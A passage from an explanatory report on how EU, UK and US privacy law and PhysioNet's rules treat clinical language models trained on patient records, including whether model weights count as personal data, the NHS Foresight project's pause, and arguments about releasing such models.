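- the likelihood that someone could extract training patients' personal data directly from the model is insignificant
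- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

Regulators assess both conditions against "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They consider what other information people may have, how much time and money an attack would take, and what technology is available. The board gives no number for "insignificant".

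It does state that the likelihood must be insignificant for *any* person whose data went into the model, so a low average is not enough. If an audit cannot rule out that an attack would expose 67 people, the hospital needs other evidence that those people are safe, such as a patient-level differential privacy guarantee with a small ε.

The board accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, and may expect different levels of testing. But regulators should also consider what would happen if an internal model leaked.

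The family-practice model would probably fail this test, because the attack costs almost nothing and a patient's relatives may well have the appointment details. A hospital would need a legal basis to use or share such a model, as it does for the notes.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. Another hospital that wants to use one should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier violation should not affect its use.

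In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names can be personal data for an organization that can restore the names, but not necessarily for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. The case was about comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, but the same reasoning could make a model's weights personal data for the hospital and not for a distant laboratory that knows nothing about its patients. That reasoning gives less support to public release, because the weights would also reach people who know the patients. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR, a change that required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

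In *When AI forgets to forget* (2026), the law firm CMS advises that training or using a model counts as processing personal data under the UK GDPR if someone could reasonably identify people from the model or its output. It recommends that developers use Tonekaboni and colleagues' tests to show that they have dealt with the risk before release.

### Weights under US health privacy law

HIPAA does not mention model weights, so whether it covers them depends on how one reads its general definitions. It protects identifiable health information held by a hospital in any form or medium. If someone can prompt a model with a patient's name and get that patient's diagnosis, there is a strong argument that the weights contain protected health information. Publishing the weights would then be a disclosure of patients' records, and permission to train the model for research would not by itself allow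 publication.

A hospital could argue that weights mostly encode general patterns and that only some patients' details are recoverable. Expert Determination offers a way to test this claim, because its outcome depends on who will receive the information. An expert might approve sharing the weights with three laboratories under contract but reject a public release. Audit results would be useful evidence in either case.

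The legal position is clearer for de-identified notes. HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not restrict notes that meet Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, so it would not normally restrict a model trained on them, even if the model reproduces long passages of a patient's history. However, if the de-identification software left real names in the notes, those notes never met Safe Harbor. An audit that extracts one of those names would alert the hospital to the problem.

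HIPAA also does little about what happens after release, because it binds health care providers, insurers and their contractors. It usually would not apply to a former partner who downloads a public model and extracts Marta's diagnosis.

Other US laws may apply even to de-identified data. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026), three lawyers at Goodwin warn companies to treat de-identification as a temporary technical condition, because AI keeps making it easier to identify people. They point to the Justice Department's 2025 Data Security Program, which restricts transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries, and generally covers de-identified data too. One example in the program's rules is a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. Licensing the chatbot to a restricted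 buyer is illegal if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer could use it to obtain the data.

### PhysioNet's rule for models trained on MIMIC

PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, asks researchers in its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) to treat any model derived from the database as containing sensitive information. If they share the model, they should do so on PhysioNet, under the agreement that covers the original data. That agreement prohibits users from trying to identify anyone or sharing their access, and requires them to report anything they find that might identify a person.

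The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to audit a model to know that it is covered. For the same reason, it treats a small classifier that predicts readmissions the same as a generative model that can write out a patient's history. The guidelines also make no exception for models trained with differential privacy.

The agreement also affects the use of commercial models. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that researchers may not share the data with third parties, including by sending it to online services. It strongly recommends running language models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must ensure it does not keep the data, and PhysioNet advises them to check that it does not train on the data or let staff read it. A company that trained on researchers' prompts could put patient histories into a model that PhysioNet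 does not control.

Some developers apply similar conditions elsewhere. One model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, is available only to people who accept a health data license, prove they have completed research ethics training and agree not to use the model in experiments that harm people.

### The pause of NHS England's Foresight model

Foresight shows that keeping a model in a secure system can leave other objections unresolved. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it to predict the next event in a patient's medical record, such as a diagnosis or hospital admission. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data contained more than 10 billion events from the de-identified records of about 57 million people, covering November 2018 to December 2023. The data and the trained model stayed in NHS England's secure system.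 Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model.

NHS England paused the Foresight project by early June 2025, a month after announcing it. According to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it about this use of family doctors' data, which the NHS had collected for COVID-19 research. The dispute was about permission, so the pause is not evidence that Foresight leaked anyone's records.

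Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, told reporters that it was very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified from such rich data, according to ZME Science. Patients could keep their family doctor's records out of the project, but the opt-out did not cover hospital visits or vaccinations. The researchers hoped to add clinicians' notes later, according to King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025). Notes would give the model far more personal detail to memorize.

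Little official information about the outcome is public. NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, describes the Foresight project as "currently paused". In response to a request, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the project (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

The fullest account is in *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, a campaign group that strongly opposes the project. It reports that the ICO held NHS England, not the research organization HDR UK, legally responsible for the data, which removed the basis of the doctors' complaint. It also quotes a preprint that the researchers published in August 2026. By the time of the pause, they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, but had not asked to take any results out of the secure system. According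 to medConfidential, the project was still paused after the preprint appeared.

Because the model had stayed in one place, NHS England could stop the work without tracking down copies. The same restriction prevented outsiders from checking the researchers' claims. medConfidential complains that the announcement promised benefits for patients even though no results had left the system.

### The case for wider release

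Researchers who can download a model can check its developers' results, test it on other groups of patients and look for leaks that the developers missed. Downloadable models can also greatly help smaller hospitals, many of which lack the notes, staff and computers to train their own. Hallaj and colleagues point out that widely shared genomic data sped up cancer research and that shared data helped scientists understand COVID-19 quickly. Requiring approval slows researchers down and can exclude those who don't belong to a trusted institution. Access may also end if the committee that reviews applications stops operating.

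A national model such as Foresight, which learns from a whole country's data, could serve people with rare diseases better than a model trained on a small dataset, which would include few people with any given rare disease. But these same patients may face the greatest privacy risk.

The main argument for restricting access to a model is that a public release is permanent, so if someone discovers a better attack in five years, it will work on every copy. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test large models inside secure systems and release only what they learn. Its example is a finding that dexamethasone, a steroid, leads to better outcomes for certain patients. Other researchers can check such a finding, and doctors can use it without the model.

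This works well for research that ends in a finding, but it doesn't help a small hospital that needs software to assign billing codes or summarize notes. That hospital could query a larger hospital's model instead of downloading the weights, but its queries would contain its patients' notes, which the larger hospital would then have to protect too.
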